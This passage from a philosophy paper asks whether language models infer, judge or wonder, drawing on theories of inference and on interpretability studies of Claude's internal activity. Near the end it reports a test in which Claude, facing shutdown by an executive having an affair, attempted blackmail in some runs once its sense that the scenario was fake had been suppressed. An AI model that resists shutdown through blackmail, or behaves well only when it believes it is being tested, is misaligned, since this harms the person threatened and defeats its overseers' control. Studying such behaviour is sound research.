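Gottlieb and colleagues also argue that three very different theories of inference count bad inferences as inferences. The most demanding is Paul Boghossian's. He holds that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. This rules out a case that *Inference and Experience* describes, in which a mind moves blankly from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", perhaps with no idea that the premises and conclusion are connected. But a thinker can take her premises to support a conclusion when they don't. A gambler who takes a run of losses to show that he is due a win has still made an inference, though a bad one, much as someone who sees a straight stick in water as bent still sees the stick.

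Boghossian's requirement is controversial even for people. One worry is that it leads to a regress. If taking premises to support a conclusion means applying a rule, the thinker may need another inference to work out that the rule applies, and so on. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the requirement. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the requirement can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, takes a middle position, in which a reasoner appreciates that a conclusion follows by having a feeling that it does, and needs no further belief about her reasoning.

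In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) offer the second theory, that the core of inference is a simpler process called a bare inferential transition. The thoughts involved must have parts arranged somewhat like the words of a sentence. The thinker must move from one thought to another because of this structure, following a rule built into its mind, and nothing else may intervene to cause the move. For example, a thinker with the right rule will go from "the clock is off" and "if the clock is off, the report is late" to "the report is late", and will do the same with thoughts of the same form about chairs. It need not be conscious of the rule. If the thinker is also disposed to endorse the transition, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call it a "rich inferential transition".

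This theory doesn't require the rule to be a good one. A mind could have a built-in rule that took it from "the report is late" and the same conditional to "the clock is off", and it would then consistently make bad inferences. A mind may also have a good rule that it seldom follows because other factors interfere. Its lapses may not be inferences, but only a mind with rules of inference can lapse from them, so it must be able to infer.

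Cameron Buckner's theory is the least demanding. He describes lions that don't usually hunt giraffes but have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. When a lioness sees a giraffe in the sand, she groups the scene with past successful hunts and attacks. Buckner counts this as an inference, although it uses neither sentences nor logical rules. If a storm has left slightly too little sand to trap the giraffe, the lioness will make the same inference and be kicked in the head.

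All three theories therefore allow for bad inferences, but they differ over whether models make any inferences. Millière and Buckner point out that a theory like Boghossian's excludes models if they have no beliefs or aims of their own. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, the answer depends on whether models have thoughts with the right structure, which researchers would have to test by experiments on the models' internal activity. On Buckner's theory, a model infers if it moves from one internal state to the next by general procedures that are sensitive to structure, and not only by memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

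### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the argument that models don't think, but they doubt that models infer. They distinguish being irrational from being "arational", or neither rational nor irrational. Rocks are arational because they don't think. But a mind could also be arational if each of its thoughts simply brought up the next, without seeming to support it. They argue that if models think at all, they probably think only in this way.

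People sometimes think by association too. The word "unscrupulous" may make someone think of lawyers, though she doesn't infer anything about lawyers from it. An association between two thoughts has no meaning of its own and only makes one likely to occur after the other. It can be stronger in one direction. For example, "mango" brings fruit to mind more reliably than "fruit" brings mangoes to mind. The claim that models only associate goes further than the familiar point that neural networks work by strengthening and weakening connections, because a network built from such connections might still carry out inferences, as a brain does.

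Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of thinking by what can change them. In an example they borrow from Mandelbaum, someone eats lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, and vomits. From then on, the smell makes her feel sick. Telling her that the fish was poisoned, and that lutefisk is normally harmless, does nothing to remove the feeling. If she had instead inferred that lutefisk is bad for her, the news about the poison would have been a good reason to change her mind.

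Psychologists know two ways of changing an association. In extinction, the associated things stop occurring together. A dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell will gradually stop if the bell keeps ringing without food. In counterconditioning, the association acquires the opposite value, as when a dog that likes to leave the yard gets a shock from its collar every time it tries. Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a thinker's move from one thought to another is associative if the only direct ways to change it are extinction and counterconditioning, rather than giving the thinker reasons. The word "direct" excludes causes like brain damage, which would disrupt any sort of thinking.

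The proposal assumes that association and inference are reasonably distinct. Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association, and *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* describes a continuum from mere causal links to conscious reasoning in words. If either view is right, a model that only associates could still make modest inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the distinction may not be perfectly sharp, but they think the test still works if every direct way of changing a model is extinction or counterconditioning.

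### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model that has seen only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and therefore always writes "furiously" after "sleep". If engineers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will gradually switch to something like "peacefully", which they consider a clear case of extinction.

Engineers can also fine-tune a model on people's ratings of its answers. A model that has learned from internet forums might tell users, "That's a stupid question." When raters give this reply low marks, the training procedure adjusts the weights until the model stops producing it. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as counterconditioning, with the low mark serving as the shock. They define a negative value by how it discourages behaviour, so the model need not feel anything.

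Another option is to change a setting such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, the model might always answer "Where is Paris?" with "France". At a higher setting, it might answer "In France" or "France, which is in Europe". Gottlieb and colleagues say this isn't a direct change to any particular train of thought. They compare it to wiring someone's brain so that she thinks of food whenever she attempts an equation, which would reveal nothing about how she did equations before.

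Gottlieb and colleagues are right about the temperature, but their account of training is less convincing. A child who has hundreds of sums marked also gets repeated correction and reward, and she learns a method of adding that works on numbers she has never seen. So the fact that training works by correction and reward doesn't show that it produces an association. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that a teacher can also explain to the child where she went wrong, whereas nobody can do that with a model. Their argument therefore depends on what happens when someone chats with a model.

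Chatting with a model certainly looks like giving it reasons, and can even look like teaching it. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model will pair 4 with 9, apparently by finding the rule "double the first number and add one". Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like real learning and not much like associative learning. This is awkward for them, because if chatting directly changes a model's transitions between thoughts without extinction or counterconditioning, then those aren't the only direct ways to change them, whether or not the change is rational. They suggest that chatting may not change the transitions at all, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

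### Reasons and fixed weights

Gottlieb and colleagues also appeal to the weights to argue that chatting can't give a model reasons. A good reason for doing something may not be the reason someone does it. Vegetables are healthy, but a boy may eat his only to please his parents. Suppose a user tells a model that Baltimore isn't in Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this is a good reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. But for it to be the model's own reason, the model has to believe it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are plausibly stored in its weights, and chatting doesn't alter the weights. The model therefore can't come to believe what the user said or change its mind for that reason.

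Philosophers disagree about whether the reasons people act on are beliefs, propositions or facts, but Gottlieb and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because nobody can act on a proposition or a fact without believing it. They also consider whether a user might rationally change a model's thinking just by directing its attention to part of the conversation. Following Susanna Siegel, they say that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when an employer looks only at certain parts of a CV because of a conclusion he has drawn from a prejudice. We therefore need to know whether models infer before we can use their attention as evidence that they do. That is a fair point, but it is no evidence that models only associate.

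The argument about weights is stronger because it would show that chatting can't provide a model with reasons. Its weak point is the claim that believing something requires a change in the weights. That is plausible for standing beliefs, but Gottlieb and colleagues also count judgements as thoughts. If someone hears that Baltimore isn't in Texas, judges that it isn't, and withdraws her earlier claim, she has acted for a reason, even if she forgets the exchange by lunchtime. The argument doesn't show that a model can't judge that a user's statement is true, and that judgement could supply the reason.

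A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming lasting memories can still follow a conversation. If a nurse tells him that his sister's train arrives at four and that the station is half an hour away, he can infer that someone should leave by half past three to meet her. If the nurse then corrects the arrival time to five, he can change his answer to half past four. Ten minutes later he has forgotten all of it, but he made an inference and revised it for a good reason without storing anything in long-term memory. *Agentic Large Language Models*, by Plaat and colleagues, makes a similar comparison when it says that learning from the context suffers from "long-term memory loss".

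Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that the man did briefly believe what the nurse told him, because something in his brain changed for long enough to hold it. But the model's internal activity also changes when the user's sentence is in the context, and the change affects what it writes for as long as the sentence remains there. Gottlieb and colleagues might insist that a belief requires a change in the connections between neurons, not just in their activity. We then couldn't say whether the man was reasoning until we found out how his brain stores a train time for a few minutes, which seems absurd given that he has just worked out when to leave.

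The example shows that a fixed long-term memory doesn't prevent someone from having reasons, but it doesn't show that models have them. A model might write "half past three" without accepting anything the nurse said, just as it might when writing a story about a nurse. We would still need evidence that the model judged the train to be due at four.

Gottlieb and colleagues' argument also depends on whether the beliefs the weights are supposed to contain belong to the model or to its many running instances. They usually talk about the model, and they hope the distinction doesn't matter. All the instances share one set of weights, but each has its own context, and its dispositions depend on both. An instance that has read the nurse's correction will answer questions about the train differently from one that hasn't. If having a belief means having certain dispositions, an instance can acquire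 a belief while the weights stay the same. A running instance was also the most plausible candidate for what judges that the clock is off.

### An agent that rereads its notes

The patient would have less difficulty if he kept a diary, and language agents do keep something like one. Suppose the agent in the invented record starts a new session a week later. The harness puts the agent's old note into the context: "Nightly report late: server clock an hour off." When someone says the report is late again, the agent checks the clock first. An engineer then tells it that she has replaced the clock, and that last week's trouble was caused by a full disk. The agent corrects its note, and in later sessions it checks the disk first.

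The weights stay the same throughout, so if the note is one of the agent's beliefs, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would say, the agent has acquired and revised a lasting belief without any change to them. If the note is more like a cook's recipe card, the agent is in the patient's position at the start of every session. It has to read the note again, but it can still reason from it.

The change in the agent's behavior is also very unlike extinction. One sentence was enough to cause it, without dozens of late reports and working clocks, and another sentence, such as "Sorry, I was looking at the wrong server", should be enough to reverse it. The person who can't face lutefisk can't lose that aversion so easily.

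The best reply is that the engineer changed only what the agent started from. On this view, training had already linked the combination of a late report and a note about a full disk to checking the disk, and the engineer merely supplied the note. This might be true, but we could say the same about people. When the nurse corrected the time of the train, she gave the patient a new premise and left his method of subtracting half an hour unchanged. Reasons often work this way, and if that doesn't count as changing a transition between thoughts, then much of human inference also fails the test.

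Written reasoning raises the same issue within a single session. If the agent writes that a full disk would also have stopped the backup, that sentence becomes part of the context and can affect what the agent writes next, again without changing the weights. The argument about fixed weights can't settle whether the later steps really depend on the earlier ones, so we need experiments to find out.

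### Associations and rules

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach a conclusion close to Gottlieb and colleagues' by a different argument. They discuss abduction, which means inferring an explanation from evidence, as an engineer does when she works out why a report is late. In their view, models produce text from learned associations and only appear to reason this way, because the training text contains patterns of human reasoning. But trainee engineers also learn from other people's reports how to diagnose faults, and we don't conclude that they never learn to reason. It matters more whether the learner can apply the patterns to something unfamiliar.

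One way to find out is to test whether a system can draw a conclusion about a case for which it has no separate association. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and models a game with four nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq". For each word, the player had to choose "left" or "right", and a correct choice won $25 or $5. From time to time, all the correct answers switched without warning. A player who had only learned a separate response to each word would have to relearn the words one at a time, while a player who inferred that the rule had changed could get the other words right after one mistake. The models played entirely in text, with the earlier rounds in the context.

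In some sessions the models did recover after a single mistake, getting about 80 per cent of the next answers right, compared with more than 90 per cent for people. These figures overstate how well the players recovered, because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions in which a player did better than chance on that same answer, and some sessions will have qualified by luck. The proportion of qualifying sessions rose steeply with the size of the model, which is better evidence of recovery, since luck would have produced about the same proportion at every size. People still recovered in this way in far more of their sessions than the models did, and in many other sessions the models relearned the answers gradually. Even the commercial models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were not the newest.

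If models only associated, the quick recoveries would be surprising. A defender of the association view could say that the models had learned from their training text that when one answer in a set flips, the others usually do too. But a link that applies to any set of words, including invented ones, is already much like a rule. Millière and Buckner, drawing on Nicholas Shea, distinguish transitions that depend on particular contents from those that don't. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those words, whereas the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" works whatever P and Q are about.

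That models reason well in some sessions and badly in others is no reason to deny that they ever infer. People more readily accept an invalid argument when they like its conclusion, and they do better on some logical puzzles about underage drinkers than on the same puzzles about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in models in 2024. A thinker can follow rules and still be helped or hindered by the subject matter. The claim that models only associate covers all their thinking, so even occasional inferences would refute it.

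### Judging and wondering without inferring

Even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right that language agents have thoughts but move between them only by association, such agents might still make judgements. If judging is activating a belief, as on the view Ball sketches, an association can activate one. The woman on the train who pictures her door handle and thinks "Yes, it's locked" may not be inferring anything. In the same way, a question about France might activate an agent's belief that Paris is the capital.

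A model that only associates would have more trouble judging. The agent in the record had no stored belief that this server's clock was an hour off, so it had to get the thought from somewhere else. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that associating two ideas doesn't combine them into a claim. For example, someone can associate lawyers with being unscrupulous without judging that they are. Likewise, an agent that associates late reports with clocks, and clocks with being an hour off, hasn't yet thought that this clock is an hour off. If another person had already written that sentence in the context, the agent could have taken the whole thought from there. If the agent instead produced the sentence by comparing two times, either something other than association combined the ideas or the agent wrote the sentence without having the thought.

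Even if the thought did occur, it would be a strange judgement, because accounts of judging generally require some responsiveness to evidence. In a purely associative mind, the clock's reading could cause the thought that the clock is off the way a bad smell causes nausea, but it would not be the agent's reason for accepting the thought. On Dorsch's account, the agent would also have to experience the judgement as a response to evidence, and that experience would be mistaken.

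Whether a purely associative agent can wonder depends on the account of wondering. For Drucker, someone who wonders has to test possible answers. A late report could remind a purely associative agent of time zones, full disks and crashes, one after another. But the agent couldn't reason that a full disk would have stopped the backup, notice that the backup ran, and reject the disk as the cause, so on Drucker's account it wouldn't be wondering. A defender of that account could avoid this result only by accepting something like Buckner's view that comparing the present case with earlier ones is already a way of testing an answer.

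Deigan's account is more accommodating. Cravings often come from associations, as when passing a bakery makes someone want bread. If a purely associative agent could have desires at all, an unexplained delay might make it crave to know the cause. The same goes for Carruthers's questioning attitude, which a dog can have when a ball seems to vanish. Such an agent could want the answer and perhaps search for it. It could even stop wondering if finding the right words ended the craving, but it couldn't have worked out for itself that they were the right ones.

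## Evidence from inside the models

When the agent in the invented record wrote that the server's clock was an hour off, it may have compared two times and accepted the result, or it may only have produced a likely sentence. An engineer with access to the model can look for the difference in the model's internal activity. She can record every number the network computes while producing the sentence, change some of them and run the network again. No neuroscientist can do this with a person. It is harder to work out what the numbers represent, and harder still to tell whether a state that represents the clock as wrong is a judgement that it is wrong.

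### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one piece of information in a network's activity. To make a probe for cats, researchers show the network many pictures, record the activity each one causes, and train the classifier to separate the recordings for cats from the rest. If it succeeds on new pictures, the activity carries information about cats. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing a language model to scanning people's brains while they consider a claim and inferring from the scans alone who believes it.

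A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so researchers also intervene by changing the network's activity and observing the effect on its output. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity. The model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had evidently been using that information.

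In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a similar result for whole propositions. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, and found that they could use probes of its activity to identify which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activity to represent a white piece on a square that held a black one, the network's next moves suited a white piece there.

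The Othello network represented the board and used that representation. It is less clear whether the network accepted that the board was that way, because a human player also pictures the board after a move she is only considering, and that picture guides her thinking. If Mandelbaum is right that people believe whatever they consider until they reject it, a network that can't reject anything might accept everything it represents. But if people can entertain a proposition neutrally, as Kriegel argues, accepting it takes something more, which the Othello experiment didn't test for.

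Researchers can also try to give a model a new belief. In 2022 Meng and colleagues looked for the activity that led GPT-J, an old language model, to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activity for the tower's name so that the model no longer answered correctly, then restored the original activity one layer at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. Apart from the layer just before the output, activity in a middle layer mattered most. Researchers can retrain that layer so that a model places the tower in Rome, and the edited model then advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome.

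A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome seems to have a belief with consequences, but Chalmers points out that the effect is fragile. When given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who thought the tower was in Rome would. The edit also changes the model's weights, so at best it implants a standing belief. We would need other evidence to show that the model ever judges that the tower is in Rome.

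### Four standards for an internal belief

We can find out how likely a person thinks something is by offering her bets, but this is hard to do with a language model, which has no obvious use for the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a feature that distinguishes the claims it treats as true from those it treats as false and that helps determine what it writes. They suggest four standards that such a feature should meet, at least to a fair degree, before anyone calls it a belief.

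They call the first standard accuracy. On subjects where the model ought to know the answers, most of the claims it marks as true should be true. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used this standard alone to train probes on true and false sentences, and the probes did very well. But none of the sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

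This mistake is hard to avoid. Researchers can only train a probe for truth on claims whose truth is settled, and settled truths tend to share other properties, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe might be detecting one of these properties instead of truth.

The second standard is coherence. The marks should be roughly consistent, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Burns and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2022, and it also proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it. They argue that too many things besides belief are coherent. The events of a novel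 can fit together, for example, though nobody believes they happened.

The third standard, uniformity, requires the same way of reading the marks to work for cities, numbers and people. A probe would fail if its answers had to be reversed when the subject changed. The fourth standard, use, requires the marks to guide what the model does, which researchers can check by altering the marks and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

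The failures with negation led researchers, including Marks and Tegmark in 2023, to look for representations of truth that hold across logical combinations of sentences. These studies all used models from before 2025, so they are outdated as evidence of what models can do. The standards are still useful because a probe trained on a newer model could make the same mistakes.

Herrmann and Levinstein write about belief, but the mark they want to find would be closer to a judgement. Probes read activity that occurs while the model is processing a particular sentence. If the model marks the sentence as true at that moment and then relies on the mark, this is an event that has a content, involves acceptance and affects what follows. The four standards do not include responsiveness to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring the model's beliefs to be reasonable, but chose accuracy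 because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. To count the mark on "The clock is an hour off" as a judgement, we would also have to check that it changes with the evidence.

### Logging attitudes as they occur

Chalmers wants researchers to build a system that reads a model's computations and keeps a running list of the model's attitudes, which he calls a thought log. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, he suggests the log could include only occurrent attitudes, such as active judgements.

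The chess entry shows why such a log would need more than a list of active ideas. The program judges only that the queen move would win, not that it will make the move. In a more alarming example from Chalmers, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when we know which proposition a system represents, we still need to know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it.

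Current methods can find some concepts and propositions in a model's activity, but Chalmers doesn't think any of them yet identifies attitudes in general. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a second network to break down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at once. Just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Claude keep bringing up the bridge. These units mostly correspond to concepts rather than propositions. In the same year, Feng and colleagues combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and another that detected which name went with which country. They could then read off that Greg lives in Italy, for example, but only for types of proposition they had chosen beforehand.

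His proposal has no entry for wondering, since the attitudes he discusses, such as belief, desire, supposition and hope, are attitudes to propositions. But he allows for "generalized" attitudes with other objects, so a log could in principle include "Wonder: why is the report late?" He also proposes a fuller log that links each attitude to the earlier ones that were the system's reasons for it. This would help with the dispute about association, because the log of a mind that only associated would contain thoughts but no such links.

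A critic could object that a log of a system's attitudes assumes the system has attitudes. Chalmers replies that engineers can use an undemanding notion on which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This is sensible for engineers, but it doesn't help us find out whether language agents judge. A thermostat's log would also contain an entry for the temperature, and hardly anyone would call that entry a judgement. Chalmers treats finding out whether systems have genuine mental states as a separate project that the same methods could help with.

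### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a method that partly provides such a log. The method, called the Jacobian lens, lists the words that the activity at any given point in a model's processing would tend to make the model say, immediately or later.

To construct the lens, they measure how a small change in the activity at one layer would alter the activity at the last layer, and average the result over a thousand texts:

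*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)]

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position *t*, *h*(final, *t′*) is the corresponding list at the last layer for that token or a later one, and E is the average over positions and texts. Multiplying the activity at layer ℓ by *J*(ℓ), then applying the model's usual step for turning its last layer into predictions, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Averaging removes effects specific to particular texts and leaves what the activity would make the model output in general.

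Each word corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, and usually only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that combinations of so few directions can capture. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activity. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main tests on a smaller and a larger Claude model.

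The lens predicts what a model says, which is unsurprising given how it was built. When Claude is asked to think of a sport, "soccer" appears in the reading just before Claude names soccer, and swapping the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" makes Claude answer "rugby". More interestingly, the same directions also affect reasoning that the model never puts into words.

A concept can appear in the J-space without the model accepting any claim about it, though. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange", and sometimes "lemon", along with words such as "imagine" and "thoughts". None of these words needs to be part of a true or false claim, so if this is a mental act at all, it is at most like dwelling on an idea. When the researchers told the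 model to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they asked the model to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People have similar trouble when they try not to think of a white bear.

### Intermediate steps

Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal and then recalling how many legs it has. The word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They tried such swaps on 50 two-step questions, each time with a randomly chosen alternative. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new intermediate step in 70 per cent of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54 per cent.

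The direction for "ant" might already contain a little of "six", in which case the swap would only have inserted the answer. A test of this possibility compared swapping the intermediate steps with swapping the answers. Swaps of the intermediate steps took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model works out "spider" before "eight". Opus 4.5 showed a longer series of steps when it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In successive layers, the leading number was 21, then 42, then 49.

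They also tested whether these word directions matter more than other activity that represents the same thing. Using a different method, they found each intermediate concept's representation and split it into a smaller part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Across 90 questions, swapping the part inside redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

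These results are difficult to explain if models only associate. Spiders might bring eight to mind, but the same change can lead to several different answers. Replacing "France" with "China" made Claude give China's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. Association probably does explain many simple facts, since "France" and "capital" could jointly bring Paris to mind. It is a less plausible explanation for the sum, since each step has to combine the previous result with a new number in the way the sum requires.

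The lens doesn't show whether the model judged that the animal was a spider. A reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves out how the three are related, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a view of the contents as a loose collection of concepts may miss structure that the model imposes on them. The best evidence for a complete thought is how the model uses the concept, since it treats the spider as the animal the question describes. But someone playing along with a riddle about an imaginary animal would take the same steps, so the swaps show that the model represents a content and uses it in reasoning, but not that the model accepts it.

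### What the rest of the model can use

Even if a state inside a network amounts to accepting a proposition, it might belong only to a component of the agent. The early visual system, for example, makes inferences that a person can't report or use to solve other problems. Gurnee and colleagues offer evidence that a model can do both with the contents of its J-space.

Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during every task, but replacing it changed the answer only when the model had to report the language or reason from it. The pattern was nearly the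 same across eight passages.

A second experiment concerned the length of a line of text. Claude can break a line at roughly the right column without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and changing them changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. The model seems able to act on information without making it available for anything else, much as a typist can return the carriage at the right moment without thinking about how many characters the line has.

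When the researchers suppressed the J-space generally, Claude could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It became much worse at analogies, translation and questions with several steps. These results are more mixed than Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Claude coped much better with mathematical problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down partly substitutes for the J-space.

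Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace described by a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. They claim that the J-space has many of the functions of such a workspace. The model can report its contents, call them up when asked, reason with them and use them for different purposes, while much of its routine processing doesn't involve them. The J-space also resembles a workspace in its structure. For example, its capacity is limited, and parts of the network spread its activity more strongly than other activity.

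However, they don't claim that models have the theory's whole architecture. They found no clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace, and information passes through the layers once instead of circulating in loops, as the theory says it does in the brain. They also take no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed this version of the theory, questioned one of the researchers over several weeks, and the study changed partly in response (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026).

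This evidence matters for judging even if the comparison with the brain turns out to be poor. If the model can report that the passage is in Spanish and use this to name an author and a currency, the state does much of what a judgement does for a person, and the comparison with early vision is less apt. Dorsch and Jenkins, among others, think that judgements also have to be conscious. The state doesn't meet that requirement unless consciousness is just being available for report and reasoning.

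### Signs of accepting and rejecting

A few of the experiments come closer to showing acceptance. In one, a user tells Claude that she has taken a dose of Tylenol and that her pain is gone. If the dose was 1,000 milligrams, the lens shows "safe" at the word "is", before she has asked for anything. If it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" there instead. The version of the model from before its later training showed neither response. This is a good candidate for a judgement inside a forward pass, because it happens at a definite moment, concerns a particular dose and changes with the evidence. But the researchers only read the activity in this example, so the experiment doesn't show what the assessment led to.

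A model can also show signs of rejecting a sentence in its own answer, which suggests that its attitude to the sentence is separate from the words. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the beginnings of some of Claude's answers, including factual mistakes such as the wrong capital for a country. Words such as "false" and "although" then appeared in the lens. Claude corrected the mistake or stopped in nearly every such case, and in others where the researchers had given an imaginary person an obviously wrong preference.

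A simpler explanation is that "although" may only show the model preparing to write a correction, which is likely to follow a wrong capital. This explanation works less well when the researchers made Claude choose an option it had earlier said it did not prefer, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. "BUT" appeared in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases Claude went on to argue for the option they had given it, so in those cases the objection wasn't preparation for an imminent correction. However, these cases concern what the model prefers, not what it takes to be true. A better test of judgement would use a factual mistake that the model recognises but has some reason not to correct, as when it is playing an ignorant character.

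There is also some evidence about playing characters. When Claude played a cynic or a demon, for example, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the lens at the marker where its reply begins, but they didn't when it answered as itself. An actor similarly keeps in mind that her next lines are part of a play. But these words mark the whole reply as fiction, while an actor can believe some of what she says in character.

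The most telling experiment changed whether the model treated a situation as real. Claude played an assistant with access to a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as Claude read. The researchers then removed the directions for these words and similar ones, such as "scenario" and "simulation". Claude never attempted blackmail in the unmodified runs, and in 71 per cent of them it remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. After the removal, it made this remark in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

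A person who mistakes an emergency for a drill can think about the fire, the exits and the people upstairs just as she would if she knew it was real. But she doesn't accept that there is a fire, and this affects what she does. The change in Claude's behaviour is what we would expect if removing "fake" made it more inclined to accept the story. Still, it refused to blackmail anyone in the great majority of runs, often because it thought blackmail was wrong in any case. The researchers also removed a group of related concepts, which might have changed the model's reasoning about the story in other ways. The result is some evidence that accepting and pretending differ inside the model, but it concerns a whole situation rather than a single proposition.

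### Signs of an open question

Signs of wondering are harder to find, but one experiment at least shows that a question changes how a model processes a passage. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the same passage after two different questions. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared in the lens at several points in the passage. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. A person who reads with a question in mind also notices things that she would otherwise use without noticing. But "adjective" is the answer, not the question, and an instruction to look for adjectives might have had the same effect.

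In another case, the researchers told Claude to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, "forty" was prominent in the lens, and 39, 41, 43, thirty and fifty also appeared. But there is no sign that the model was testing these possible answers, as Drucker's account of wondering requires. The numbers could just as well reflect a rough estimate, as when someone glances at a crowd and senses that there are about forty people without asking herself whether there are 41.

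Uncertainty in the input doesn't seem to produce an open question either. Gurnee and colleagues blended the numbers a model uses to represent two countries, and put the blend where a country's name would go in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activity reflected the proportions of the blend. From somewhat more than a third of the way through the network, it usually settled close to one country or the other. This is more like seeing a blurred figure as one friend or another than like wondering who it is. The experiment doesn't show that models can't keep questions open, because nothing in the sentences raised the question of which country it was.

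Someone who wonders for more than a moment also has to keep the question in mind, or return to it, while other things happen. As Claude read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were detectable in the lens at any point. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals mostly disappeared from the lens after a few words. This suggests an open question would soon be displaced once the agent started reading a tool's output. The question would still be in the context, though, so the model could return to it. The citrus fruits stayed in the lens while Claude was copying an unrelated sentence, so it can hold on to a topic when it has a reason to.

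### Comparing attitudes to one proposition

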